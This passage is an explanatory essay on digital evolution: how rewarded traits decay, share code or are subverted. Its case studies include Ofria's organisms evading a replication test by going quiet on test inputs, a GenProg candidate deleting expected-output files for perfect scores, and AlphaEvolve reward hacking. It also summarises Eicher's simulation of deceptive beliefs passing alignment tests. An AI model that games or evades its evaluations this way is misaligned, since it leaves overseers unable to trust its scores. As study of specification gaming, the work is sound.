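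The evidence from bacteria is less settled. In a long-running experiment that Lenski started, populations of *E. coli* live on glucose alone. Ostrowski reports that after 20,000 generations they had become worse at using other nutrients, with the same abilities declining across populations. Populations with unusually high mutation rates had not lost significantly more. Both findings suggest that selection favoured the losses. Leiby and Marx, in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, tested the same populations on a range of nutrients and concluded instead that the losses came mainly from accumulated mutations. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, argues that selection and mutation accumulation may act at the same time, as they do in the lines of descent in Avida.

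### A signal written into the ancestor

The functions in Ostrowski's experiment had evolved under a reward, and nobody had written them by hand. Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015), in *Context matters*, came closer to testing a hand-written trait. To study why animals so often lose the signals they use to attract mates, they added two instructions to Avida's language, one that broadcasts a mating signal and one that receives signals. They placed one copy of each in the ancestor.

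These organisms reproduced sexually. A receiver remembered the last eight signals it had picked up and chose the sender with the highest merit. Each parent deposited a copied genome in a shared store, and Avida recombined the chooser's copy with the chosen mate's to make one offspring. Weigel and colleagues first let a population evolve under a rule that made signalling necessary for mating, then used that population to start every treatment. They varied four things:

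- Preference: the strength of the receivers' preference for the best signaller was 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent. At zero they ignored the signals' information about quality.
- Need to signal: in half the treatments, an organism that had received no signal failed to mate. In the other half it mated with a random member of the population.
- Distance in the code: the two instructions were either adjacent or as far apart as the circular genome allowed.
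- Population size: the maximum ranged from about 340 to about 7,100 organisms.

Each combination had 50 replicates, each run for 50,000 updates (about 700 generations). Weigel and colleagues report about 250 combinations in their abstract but 150 (7,500 runs) in their methods. The factors they list multiply to 100 (5 × 2 × 2 × 5), or 5,000 runs. They may have reached 150 by counting the original population's signalling rule as a third condition, since they also recorded data under it, but nothing in the design explains 250. The discrepancy affects the amount of data behind the results more than their direction, because the differences between treatments were very large.

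Weigel and colleagues plotted the percentages of organisms that had stopped signalling and compared the factors by their F-values, which measure how much variation a factor explains relative to the variation left over. Preference had the largest F-value (311,300), followed by the need to signal (32,630), distance in the code (6,112) and population size (78). But nearly all the effect of preference came from the difference between no preference and some preference. When they left out the runs with zero preference, its F-value fell to 1.7, which is not statistically significant. A preference of 25 per cent thus preserved signalling about as well as a preference of 100 per cent, and signalling disappeared "almost immediately or not at all".

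The size of the trait probably explains much of why a modest preference was enough, when a 7.5 per cent bonus failed to keep any of Nelson and Sanford's functions in half the population. Sending a signal takes one instruction, and Weigel and colleagues set the chance of miscopying an instruction at 0.75 per cent. By the condition s > u/(1 − u), an advantage of about 0.76 per cent would be enough for the trait to persist. This is only a rough guide, because sexual recombination also moves instructions around, but a trait that occupies so little code should need only a small advantage.

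Populations lost signalling more often when the two instructions were far apart in the code, but only if organisms had to signal. Population size made little difference as long as receivers had any preference. When receivers had no preference, small populations were especially likely to lose the signal, and their results varied more.

The populations with zero preference lost signalling in two ways. Where organisms had to signal in order to mate, receivers with no preference couldn't identify a mate, so the populations soon died out and signalling disappeared with them. Where signalling was optional, the populations survived by mating at random and lost much of their signalling, in some cases all of it. The runs with optional signalling are the real test of relaxed selection, and in them a hand-written trait decayed within 700 generations.

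Weigel and colleagues describe optional signalling without preference as selectively neutral, which would mean it was lost through accumulated mutations. They also note that both instructions use processor time. An organism that had lost them should have copied itself slightly faster, so selection may have favoured the loss. The measurements can't settle this because they cover how many organisms could still signal, but not the fitness effect of each mutation.

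In Weigel and colleagues' experiment, preference was a software setting, so it could not decay. Animals inherit their preferences, which the researchers say often reduce fitness and are frequently lost. A signal that depends on an evolving preference would probably be lost more easily than their results suggest.

### Whether lost traits return

A designer who notices that a trait has disappeared might try restoring the reward for it. This should fail under a modern reading of Dollo's law, a long-standing principle in biology, because mutations accumulate in the genes that a lost structure needs. However, Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo’s law of evolution*, discuss several reports of lost structures reappearing, some in natural populations and others after genetic engineering.

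Yedid tested this question on EQU in *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms* (2007), and published the work with Ofria and Lenski in 2008. Rewards came from limited resources. Organisms that performed simple functions released by-products that fed organisms that performed harder ones, with EQU at the top of the chain. After 100,000 updates, 87 of 100 populations had evolved EQU. Yedid then cut the resource supply to a hundredth of its level for 5,000 updates, then restored it for another 100,000.

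During the shortage, organisms gained almost nothing from spending time on difficult functions, so selection actively favoured simpler programs, and populations quickly lost those functions. By the end, only eight of the 87 populations still performed EQU, and nine of 88 still performed XOR. Simple functions generally lasted far better: NOT was present in all 100 populations and OR-NOT in 92, although AND, which is also simple, survived in just 29.

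Yedid analysed 78 of the populations that had lost EQU, and it returned in 52 of them, or 67 per cent. Among 13 populations that had not evolved EQU before the shortage, only three did so during or after it. Yedid concludes that EQU is more likely to evolve where it has evolved before. But those 13 populations had already failed to evolve it under full rewards, so they may have been unlikely to evolve it anyway. EQU was less likely to return than to evolve the first time, when 87 per cent of populations evolved it within 100,000 updates. Yedid suggests this is because adapting to scarcity had led the organisms down evolutionary paths from which complex functions are harder to reach.

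In 31 of the 52 populations, EQU returned in a lineage that had never performed it. In 19 of those 31, the descendants of the original performers had died out by the end of the shortage.

Luck played a large part in whether EQU came back. Yedid took the most common surviving descendant of the original EQU performers from each of 45 populations and used it to start 20 new runs. EQU evolved again in 69 per cent of runs, whether the founder came from a population where EQU had returned (444 of 640 runs) or from one where it had not (180 of 260). Individual founders differed widely, however. In one population, the most common survivor regained EQU in only four of 20 runs, while a relative did so in all 20. The new runs measure what a lineage could do when protected from competition with other survivors.

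All these recoveries depended on more than the reward for EQU, because Yedid restored the resources for every function at once. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it never evolved from scratch. Once the simpler functions have decayed too, restoring only the reward for the function the designer cares about might therefore achieve very little.

Lineages that had performed EQU before regained it only partly through their old code. In lineages that still performed EQU just before the shortage, an average of 27 per cent of the instructions behind the original function took part in the new one. The average was 45 per cent in lineages that had already lost EQU by then, but the two groups varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. One organism's new version used 18 instructions, 13 of them inherited from the old version. In another, eight of the original 15 instructions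 survived the shortage, but EQU evolved again in a different part of the genome and used none of them.

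## Traits that share code with other traits

Some of the functions that Ostrowski stopped rewarding lasted because they shared code with EQU. This is an example of pleiotropy, in which one gene or piece of code affects several traits. Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, call pleiotropy a major constraint on evolution because organisms may be unable to improve one trait without damaging others that depend on the same genes.

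Functions in Avida come to share code because programs often use the result of one computation as an input to another. The programs could compute each function separately, but that may be less efficient.

### Knockout maps

To find out which instructions a function depends on, researchers replace the instructions in a genome one at a time with a null instruction, which does nothing. They run each altered program and record which functions fail. The results form a map with a row for each instruction and a column for each function.

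Lenski and colleagues mapped the instructions that each function needed in the first organism to perform EQU in the lineage they followed. Of the 35 instructions that EQU needed, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and three for replication. Ostrowski mapped all ten of her generalists and counted, for each function, the instructions that it needed but EQU did not. Functions with no such instructions were the most likely to survive when she rewarded only EQU, and the chance of survival fell quickly as the number rose. Mutation pressure should produce this pattern, because an organism with a copying error in the shared instructions loses its EQU reward. Only errors in the separate instructions can remove an unrewarded function while leaving that reward intact, so the loss rate u effectively depends only on the separate instructions.

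Knockout maps miss instructions that have a working duplicate elsewhere in the genome. One of the organisms that Lenski and colleagues mapped seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than their shortest hand-written version, because some of its code was redundant. The maps also test only one change at each position, although 25 other instructions could appear there. A genome of 59 instructions therefore has 59 possible knockouts but 1,475 possible single substitutions. Some of those substitutions might break one function and spare another, even where a null instruction would break both.

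### Rewarding one function and punishing its partner

Ostrowski and colleagues tested whether selection could separate functions that shared code. They used two of the ten generalists, which they called Ancestor 1 and Ancestor 2. In both, EQU needed every instruction that OR needed, and in Ancestor 2 it also needed every instruction that AND needed. In each case, EQU needed further instructions as well. They therefore studied three pairs: OR and EQU in each ancestor, and AND and EQU in Ancestor 2.

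For each pair, they set up four environments. Two rewarded EQU, with one ignoring its partner and the other punishing it. The other two swapped the roles of EQU and its partner. They ran 100 populations of 3,600 organisms in each environment for 100,000 updates. Both of Ancestor 2's pairs used the same set of EQU-only runs, so the total was 1,100 runs instead of 1,200.

The rewards differed from Avida's usual table. Each time an organism performed EQU counted for five, OR for three and AND for two. An organism that performed EQU three times received 15 times as much processor time as an otherwise identical organism that didn't perform it. If it also performed AND three times where AND was punished, the multiplier fell to nine (15 − 6).

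The table gives Ostrowski and colleagues' counts of populations, out of 100, whose most common organism had lost the partner function by the end.

| Founder | Rewarded function | Partner | Lost when ignored | Lost when punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor 1 | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| Ancestor 1 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| Ancestor 2 | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| Ancestor 2 | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
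| Ancestor 2 | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| Ancestor 2 | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

OR and AND nearly always survived when the researchers rewarded only EQU. The descendants of Ancestor 1 even went from performing OR once per life cycle to an average of 21 times, although it was not rewarded. They were evolving to perform EQU many times, and they performed OR along with it. This is a form of hitchhiking, in which an unrewarded trait spreads because it occurs together with something rewarded.

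The protection worked in only one direction. Every population rewarded only for OR or only for AND lost EQU. The maps show that OR needs only part of the code for EQU, so mutations can break the rest without affecting OR. A designer who wanted to protect a trait this way would therefore have to make it a component of the rewarded function. If the trait were built on top of rewarded code, selection would not protect its additional instructions.

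Penalizing a trait broke most of its links to other traits. Although EQU had depended on every instruction used to perform OR, all 200 populations rewarded for EQU and penalized for OR stopped performing OR. They still performed EQU about as often as populations in which OR was not penalized.

### Why AND often survived punishment

AND was the exception, persisting in 53 of the 100 populations that lost processor time for performing it. This may be partly because the penalty for AND was smaller than the one for OR. But an organism that performed EQU and AND equally often would still have raised its multiplier by two-thirds by dropping only AND, and an advantage that large should spread quickly once the right mutation appears.

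Many mutations could break AND, but very few left EQU and the rest of the organism working, and those seldom appeared. Ostrowski and colleagues examined the step at which AND disappeared in 46 of the 47 populations that lost it (Avida could not calculate a fitness for the other). In 44 of them, the step changed one or two of the same four positions in the genome. In 27, it involved two mutations at once, whereas they expected only about 5 per cent of steps to contain more than one.

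By a rough calculation, a change that requires two specific substitutions would occur in about three runs out of 100. A run of 3,600 organisms over about 2,845 generations, the average for Ancestor 2's descendants, contains about ten million births. At the experiment's mutation rate, a genome of 59 instructions, the length of Ancestor 2, acquires a specific pair of substitutions about once in 340 million births. Several changes could remove AND, some of them single mutations, so it isn't surprising that about half the populations lost it. Many of the other 53 might have lost it in a longer run or a larger population.

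Punishing AND also unexpectedly increased how often organisms performed EQU. Populations penalized for AND performed EQU 343 times per life cycle on average, compared with 261 times in populations rewarded for EQU alone. To check that this was a real improvement, Ostrowski and colleagues measured the fitness of both groups in the environment that rewarded EQU and ignored AND. The organisms that had evolved under the penalty were significantly fitter there than those that had evolved in that environment.

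Biologists explain results like this by picturing a landscape in which height represents fitness. Populations climb towards nearby peaks, but a population on a low peak may be able to reach a higher one only through less fit intermediate forms, which make up an adaptive valley. Suppose an organism performs EQU and AND ten times each, and a mutation removes AND but cuts EQU to eight performances. Where AND is ignored, the mutation lowers the organism's multiplier from 50 to 40, and selection removes it. Where AND is punished, the multiplier starts at 30 (50 − 20), so the same mutation raises it by a third, to 40. The mutant's descendants can then improve EQU in ways that weren't possible while it shared code with AND.

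The measurements fit this account. All 46 steps that removed the AND function were beneficial in the punishing environment where they arose. When Ostrowski and colleagues tested the same steps with AND neither rewarded nor punished, 32 were harmful, nine were neutral and five were beneficial. Double mutations were frequent, and their component mutations apparently did not help on their own, which suggests that a narrower fitness valley remained even under punishment.

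Populations can occasionally cross a fitness valley without any change in the environment. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed, the last mutation before EQU appeared destroyed NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but EQU depended on the mutation and was lost when it was reversed. In the later experiment, though, 99 out of 100 populations rewarded for EQU alone kept AND, so they never moved towards the higher peak.

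A trait that survives through shared code can thus hold back the function that protects it. The experiment also suggests that a temporary penalty could cause the permanent loss of AND, because once a population has reached the higher peak without it, selection would not favor a return after the penalty ends.

### Neglect and active selection

Overlap protects a trait well when selection doesn't reward it, but poorly when the trait reduces fitness. In that case, a mutant that loses the trait without damaging the others that share its code has an advantage, so it needs to arise only a few times before its descendants take over. Overlap then protects the trait only until such a mutation appears.

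Biologists disagree about cooperation on the same point. Cooperation here means a trait that reduces its carrier's fitness and benefits its neighbours. Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, studied it in Aevol, another system of digital organisms, whose binary genomes can contain overlapping genes. They evolved 50 cooperators that secreted a shared resource, then imposed a fitness penalty on secretion. Secretion fell in every case, but least where the genes for it overlapped with genes for metabolism or shared a control region with them. When cooperation evolved from scratch, such links were unusually common only if the penalty was high.

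In *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018) reach a less encouraging conclusion. In their model, they linked cooperation to a trait that organisms needed to reproduce, which should give it the strongest possible protection. When the link was unbreakable, cooperation always beat non-cooperation. When mutations could break the link, cooperation lasted only under conditions in which it would have lasted without the link. The link delayed the loss of cooperation but did not prevent it, because a mutant had to lose the link first. They suggest that the links in Aevol may have been harder to break, or that Frénoy and colleagues may have needed longer runs or larger populations. They also show that an unbreakable link would protect any trait, including one that harms everybody.

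Others think breakable links can do more. Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, argues that some kinds of cooperation are beneficial only once they are common, and that a link can make them common enough for selection to favour them directly. *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* (2022) reports, contrary to the earlier model, that evolving links can protect groups of cells from non-cooperating lineages. Neither argument does much to explain how a trait could persist if it reduces its carriers' fitness however common it becomes and brings their group no benefit. The Avida results for such traits agree better with dos Santos and colleagues, since punished OR disappeared every time and punished AND disappeared about half the time.

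### Building a trait into necessary code

A hand-written trait usually starts in its own block of code, unlike the evolved functions in Avida, so a designer would have to make it overlap with other traits deliberately. Genetic engineers have tried this with bacteria, which tend to lose any added gene that slows their growth. DNA is read three letters at a time, so one stretch can encode two different proteins, depending on which letter the cell starts from.

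Decrulle, Frénoy and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering gene overlaps to sustain genetic constructs in vivo*, took a gene that is harmful in the presence of a certain sugar and engineered an antibiotic-resistance gene to start inside it. The overlap covered 41 per cent of the harmful gene. With the antibiotic present, it blocked about 24 per cent of the mutations that would have disabled the harmful gene, a result at the edge of statistical significance. In a strain more prone to insertions and deletions, it blocked 72 per cent. The protection was partial because the overlapping stretch contributes nothing to the resistance protein's function. An insertion or deletion there garbles everything after it, including the resistance gene, but many single-letter changes damage only the harmful gene.

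In *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes*, Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues (2023) placed an entire toxin gene inside a gene that the bacteria needed to make isoleucine, an essential nutrient. They supplied an antidote during growth and regularly tested how many cells survived without it. When they supplied isoleucine, so that the bacteria no longer needed the host gene, more than a tenth of cells had escaped the toxin after about 22 generations on average. Without added isoleucine, almost no cells in three of ten lineages had escaped it after 132 generations.

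The other seven lineages passed the one-in-ten mark, and colonies sampled from three of them had deleted the toxin gene, which they could do because it lay in a part of the host gene that the bacteria could manage without. In colonies from the seven lineages that kept the gene, the toxin still worked, but mutations had altered the genes that control its production. Chlebek and colleagues think these mutations made the toxin less of a burden on the bacteria by reducing its output, which also reduced the selective pressure to destroy it. A designed trait might similarly survive in a weaker form than its designer intended.

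Replication is the obvious thing to tie a digital organism's trait to, because every lineage needs it in every environment. Evolved programs in Avida sometimes perform logic functions inside their copy loops, but this placement alone offers little protection, because a mutation could remove the function and leave the loop running. The copying would have to depend on the function's result, for example by using it to decide when to stop. A designer could then test every single substitution, and in a genome of 59 instructions even all 1.07 million pairs of substitutions, for changes that remove the trait but spare replication. Finding none would rule out only losses that take one or two substitutions. The result would also apply only if each program had to do its own copying, unlike Tierra's parasites, which used other programs' copying code.

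## Passing the test without the intended behaviour

A population can keep earning the full reward while the behaviour the designer wanted disappears, or without ever evolving that behaviour. This is subversion, in which behaviour satisfies the measurable proxy but defeats the designed goal, as the guessing programs did in the early version of Avida. It differs from decay, in which organisms that lose a function also lose the reward for it.

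Decay shows up in the designer's measurements because the function becomes rarer, whereas under subversion the measurements hold steady or improve. A larger bonus or more accurate copying helps a population keep a decaying function. Subversion needs a different remedy, because a larger bonus also increases the advantage of organisms that earn it through an exploit, and accurate copying preserves the exploit just as well.

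An exploit can outcompete the intended behaviour even when both earn the same reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the outcome the designer intended. Simple code is more likely to arise by chance and less likely to break. At the error rate in Nelson and Sanford's default runs, copying errors would break a version of EQU that needs 28 instructions in about 21 per cent of copies, but would break a hypothetical five-instruction exploit in only about 4 per cent. Organisms with the exploit would therefore leave about 22 per cent more working copies per generation than organisms that computed EQU, and would displace them without running any faster.

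### Ofria's test for faster mutants

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, encountered a case of subversion while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms can do well by performing rewarded tasks, which speeds up their replication, or by having genomes that mutations damage less. Ofria wanted to study only the genomes' resistance to damage, so he tried to prevent replication rates from improving.

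According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment. The system removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents and left the others in the population. Replication rates held constant for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared to be dead in the test, and the system let them through because it removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents. In the population they received other inputs, performed their tasks and copied themselves faster than before. Removing slower mutants as well would have spoiled the study, because robustness matters only when harmful mutations can stay in the population.

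Lehman and colleagues do not list the mutations involved, but this behaviour could have evolved in easy steps. A mutation that stops replication only on the test inputs does almost no harm in the population, where those inputs rarely occur, so its carriers can persist by chance. If one of them then acquires a mutation that speeds up copying, it still scores zero in the test, and its descendants spread along with the code that stops them replicating there. The test may even have helped preserve that code. If Avida compared each mutant with its parent's score in the same test, any offspring in which the code had broken would replicate, score higher than its parent's zero, and be removed.

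Ofria next made the test inputs random, drawing them from the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This left no fixed pattern for a program to respond to. The change helped, but replication rates still went up, because the organisms now used the random inputs to perform tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster than its rivals.

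Randomizing the inputs failed because the test sampled variable behaviour only once. Each mutant was tested when the mutation occurred, and its exact copies were never tested. The lineage therefore risked removal once but benefited from faster replication in every later generation. Repeating the test would not have solved the problem. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and removed it if it replicated fast in any test, only about one in 1,000 of those that performed the task half the time would have passed. But 35 per cent of those that performed it a tenth of the time would have passed, so replication rates could still have crept up.

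His final fix was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked, probably because behaviour under test was now the same as behaviour in the population, so an organism could no longer appear slow without actually leaving fewer offspring. Because each organism was compared with its ancestors and not just its parent, a small gain that slipped through could not become the standard for the next generation.

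Ofria could do this because he wanted to hold replication constant, and Avida can measure replication in every organism at all times. This made the proxy the same as the goal. Few designers can measure their goals so directly.

The magazine Discover (2005) described Ofria's original test 15 years before the collection came out, so at least that part of the story is not a late recollection. In the magazine's version, he simply wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting.

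*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection that focuses on machine learning, compares the case with an incident involving the language model Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's researchers had planted a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents to see whether the model could find it. Claude found the sentence and added that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or a test. The resemblance is only partial, because Claude described the test and still answered the question, while Ofria's organisms evaded their test without any representation of what a test is. Dharna and colleagues credit the organisms with an "understanding" of the test, but the word is too generous for programs whose behaviour depends on the numbers they read.

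### Other routes to a high score

Most of the other cases in the collection use breeder selection, in which software scores the candidates and copies the best. Subversion can happen in either kind of system, but the weak point differs from case to case.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Scores improved nearly tenfold in some runs, but these creatures were again extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot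 of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Krcah's new score ruled out the exploit he had seen but still rewarded creatures for being tall. Karl Sims had run into a similar problem in 1994, when he bred creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. He gave each creature time to use up the energy stored in its starting posture before scoring began, so being tall no longer helped.

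In another experiment, the score was sound but the test conditions were flawed. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the objects at random in each generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers. But high-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by treating each object as the opposite of what its last reward had indicated.

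Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem, because a network that cannot predict the next object has to identify it to score well. Random inputs had not been enough for Ofria, whose organisms benefited from behaving unpredictably and could use the random inputs to do so.

The scoring system can also be vulnerable. GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one project, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates received perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran. With no correct output left to compare against, the scoring code gave that candidate and all the others full marks.

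Once this kind of exploit has given every candidate a perfect score, the score no longer influences which ones leave copies. Any working code in the population is then under relaxed selection, and mutations will gradually break it, as they broke the functions that Ostrowski stopped rewarding. Krcah's toppling creatures, by contrast, still had to outscore their rivals.

Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of a badly chosen objective from exploits of a flawed environment. Krcah's creatures belong in the first group and the deleted files in the second. But the grouping depends partly on how researchers chose to fix the exploit. In one example, researchers were training software agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in AI fought for them. The researchers stopped this by changing how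 the area's boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say they would have put the case in the other group if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving. The categories are therefore more useful for deciding what to fix than for explaining why an exploit evolved.

### How common subversion is

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. They chose the stories for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence that populations can subvert a proxy in many ways, but it doesn't show how often they do. Estimating that would require also counting the runs in which no subversion occurred. Krcah's first experiment gives one of the few hints about frequency, since the towers appeared only occasionally.

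Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", though they acknowledge that nobody has measured how often such surprises occur, and propose a survey. They may be right, and they have more experience of digital evolution than almost anyone, but 32 hand-picked stories cannot show that surprises are common.

The collection could also understate how common exploits are. Researchers usually fix a fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so many exploits go unrecorded. Others may go unnoticed. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q*bert that completed the first level in a particular way, after which the game did not move to the next level and kept awarding points. The best score for such systems rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades,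 and even its original developers did not know about the bug. A test that has never been exploited may not have been searched thoroughly enough.

The sequel, which collects 26 stories from the work of more than 100 researchers, has the same limitation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) comes a little closer to ordinary practice by describing how people use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs using mutations written by language models. The study describes reward hacking, another name for the subversion of a proxy, as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One evolved program created a new type of list and redefined its "length". Before a run started, a "critique agent" looked for exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers had already encountered. It was good at identifying these, but reward hacks still commonly emerged during the runs. This suggests that the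 problem is routine, but the description doesn't include the proportion of runs affected.

### Eicher's simulation

A simulation lets researchers count exactly how many harmful cases pass a test, though only under rules the modeller has chosen. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of "models" that reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test, which checks whether they behave as an evaluator wants. The simulation uses no language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief is little more than a pair of numbers: an alignment signal, a, for how good it looks on the test, and a true value, v, for how much good it does in the world.

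In the simplest version, Eicher draws each belief's signal and true value from normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation ρ. The test measures true value perfectly at ρ = 1 and gives no information about it at ρ = 0. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative; the simulation does not model any intent to deceive.

Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

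1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, Eicher sets v = Z₁ and a = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal variables. If we plot each belief as a point with coordinates Z₁ and Z₂, the points are spread evenly in every direction around the centre. Those with positive a and negative v fill a wedge with an angle of arccos(ρ), and dividing that angle by the full circle gives the formula. At ρ = 0.8, the wedge is 36.9 degrees out of 360, or about 10 per cent.

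Because half of all beliefs have a positive signal, the harmful share among beliefs that look good is twice as large.

| Correlation (ρ) | Deceptive share of all beliefs | Harmful share of beliefs with a positive signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Many harmful beliefs pass even a test that tracks true value closely. When test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true value, one in five beliefs that look good is harmful.

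Each question in the test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. Eicher then picks parents for the next generation with a probability proportional to e^(βF), where F is the score and β is the strength of selection. True value therefore has no direct effect on reproduction. With β = 15, a model that scores 0.7 is about 20 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5, but with β = 1 it is only 1.2 times as likely.

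Eicher ran each setting 50 times. As ρ went from 0 to 1, the average true value at the end rose from about −0.03 to 0.40, and the deceptive share fell from 35 per cent to zero. The average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told the populations with no deceptive beliefs from those in which about a third were deceptive.

### From 10 per cent to 32 per cent

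In this simple version, value tends to rise with the signal, so a stricter test would let through a smaller share of harmful beliefs. At ρ = 0.8, about 9 per cent of beliefs with a signal one standard deviation above average are harmful, compared with only 0.4 per cent of those two standard deviations above it. Eicher's next version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have an average signal of 0.7 and an average value of 0.7, while neutral ones average 0.2 and 0.1. Deceptive beliefs have the same average signal as benign ones but an average value of −0.7, so no pass mark can separate the two.

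The final deceptive share averaged 32 per cent when the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, and 55 per cent when it supplied half. The average true value fell to about zero once the cluster supplied 30 per cent. Eicher calls the increase from a small initial proportion troubling.

The 10 per cent and the 32 per cent measure different things, so the deceptive share did not triple. The first is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster. The second is the share of beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster they came from, and it includes many neutral beliefs because their average value is barely above zero. By a rough calculation, between 23 and 26 per cent of beliefs would meet the second definition before any selection if the benign and neutral clusters were the same size, signal and value were uncorrelated within each cluster,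 and both had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1. On those assumptions, the deceptive share rose from about a quarter to about a third.

Eicher models mutation by occasionally swapping a belief for another from the full pool. Mutation widened the gap between scores and true value. With strong selection (β = 15), the average final score was 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. But in the runs with mutation, strengthening selection from β = 1 to β = 15 lowered the average true value slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083. Mutation kept introducing beliefs with higher signals, and selection spread them regardless of their true value.

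### Better tests and better evaluators

Eicher also tried an adaptive test, in which the evaluators replaced weak or redundant questions during a run. Some of the new questions targeted deceptive beliefs that had become common. On its own, adapting the test did not raise scores significantly, and it lowered average true value by 0.060. Eicher suggests that the new questions may disrupt the population before it adapts.

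In another version, Eicher simulated improving evaluators by gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. The deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with an unchanging test. True value rose by 0.048, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Test scores fell by 0.101, presumably because harmful beliefs were losing the positive signals that had inflated the scores. A developer who judged progress by test scores would have seen the better evaluators as a setback.

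The best results came from combining adaptive tests, mutation and evaluators that improve. True value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points. The gain in value is modest on a scale where the benign and deceptive clusters are 1.4 apart. Eicher concludes that all three measures improved significantly, but the reported change in scores was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eicher also did not test the components in pairs, so the results do not show whether all three are necessary.

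Ofria's experience fits this pattern. Changing the inputs to his test was not enough while the test and the population remained separate, and he succeeded by measuring what mattered. But Eicher's simulation improves its evaluators by raising the correlation directly. The decline in deception is therefore hardly surprising, and the result does not help anyone find a more accurate test.

Eicher lists other simplifications. Beliefs act independently, their effects are summed, every model holds the same number of them, and all evaluators are alike. The starting distributions may not resemble anything in real AI systems, and the results depend heavily on them, since Eicher decided how many harmful beliefs would look good. Harmful beliefs also carry no penalty, however bad they are. If users abandoned systems that did obvious damage, selection would act on true value as well as on the test, and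 fewer deceptive beliefs would probably last. For future work, Eicher proposes adding a severe penalty for the worst beliefs.

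## Parasites, cheats and self-sacrifice

In the experiments described so far, selection came mostly from rewards and tests that people had set. In some digital worlds, it comes mainly from other organisms. Because these organisms also evolve, a trait that is useful among one set of neighbours may stop being useful among their descendants. A trait that helps others but puts its bearer at a disadvantage is especially vulnerable, because organisms that accept the help without giving any avoid that disadvantage.

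### What became of Tierra's ancestor

Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor locates parts of its own code using templates, which are patterns of four no-operations. One template marks its beginning, another its end, and a third the start of the copy procedure. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* shows how a single-bit change can produce a parasite.

The mutation turns the template for the copy procedure into the template that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those 45 into its offspring, which has no copy procedure. The offspring can't replicate alone, but when it searches for the missing template, it finds the copy procedure of an ordinary program within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions) and runs it.

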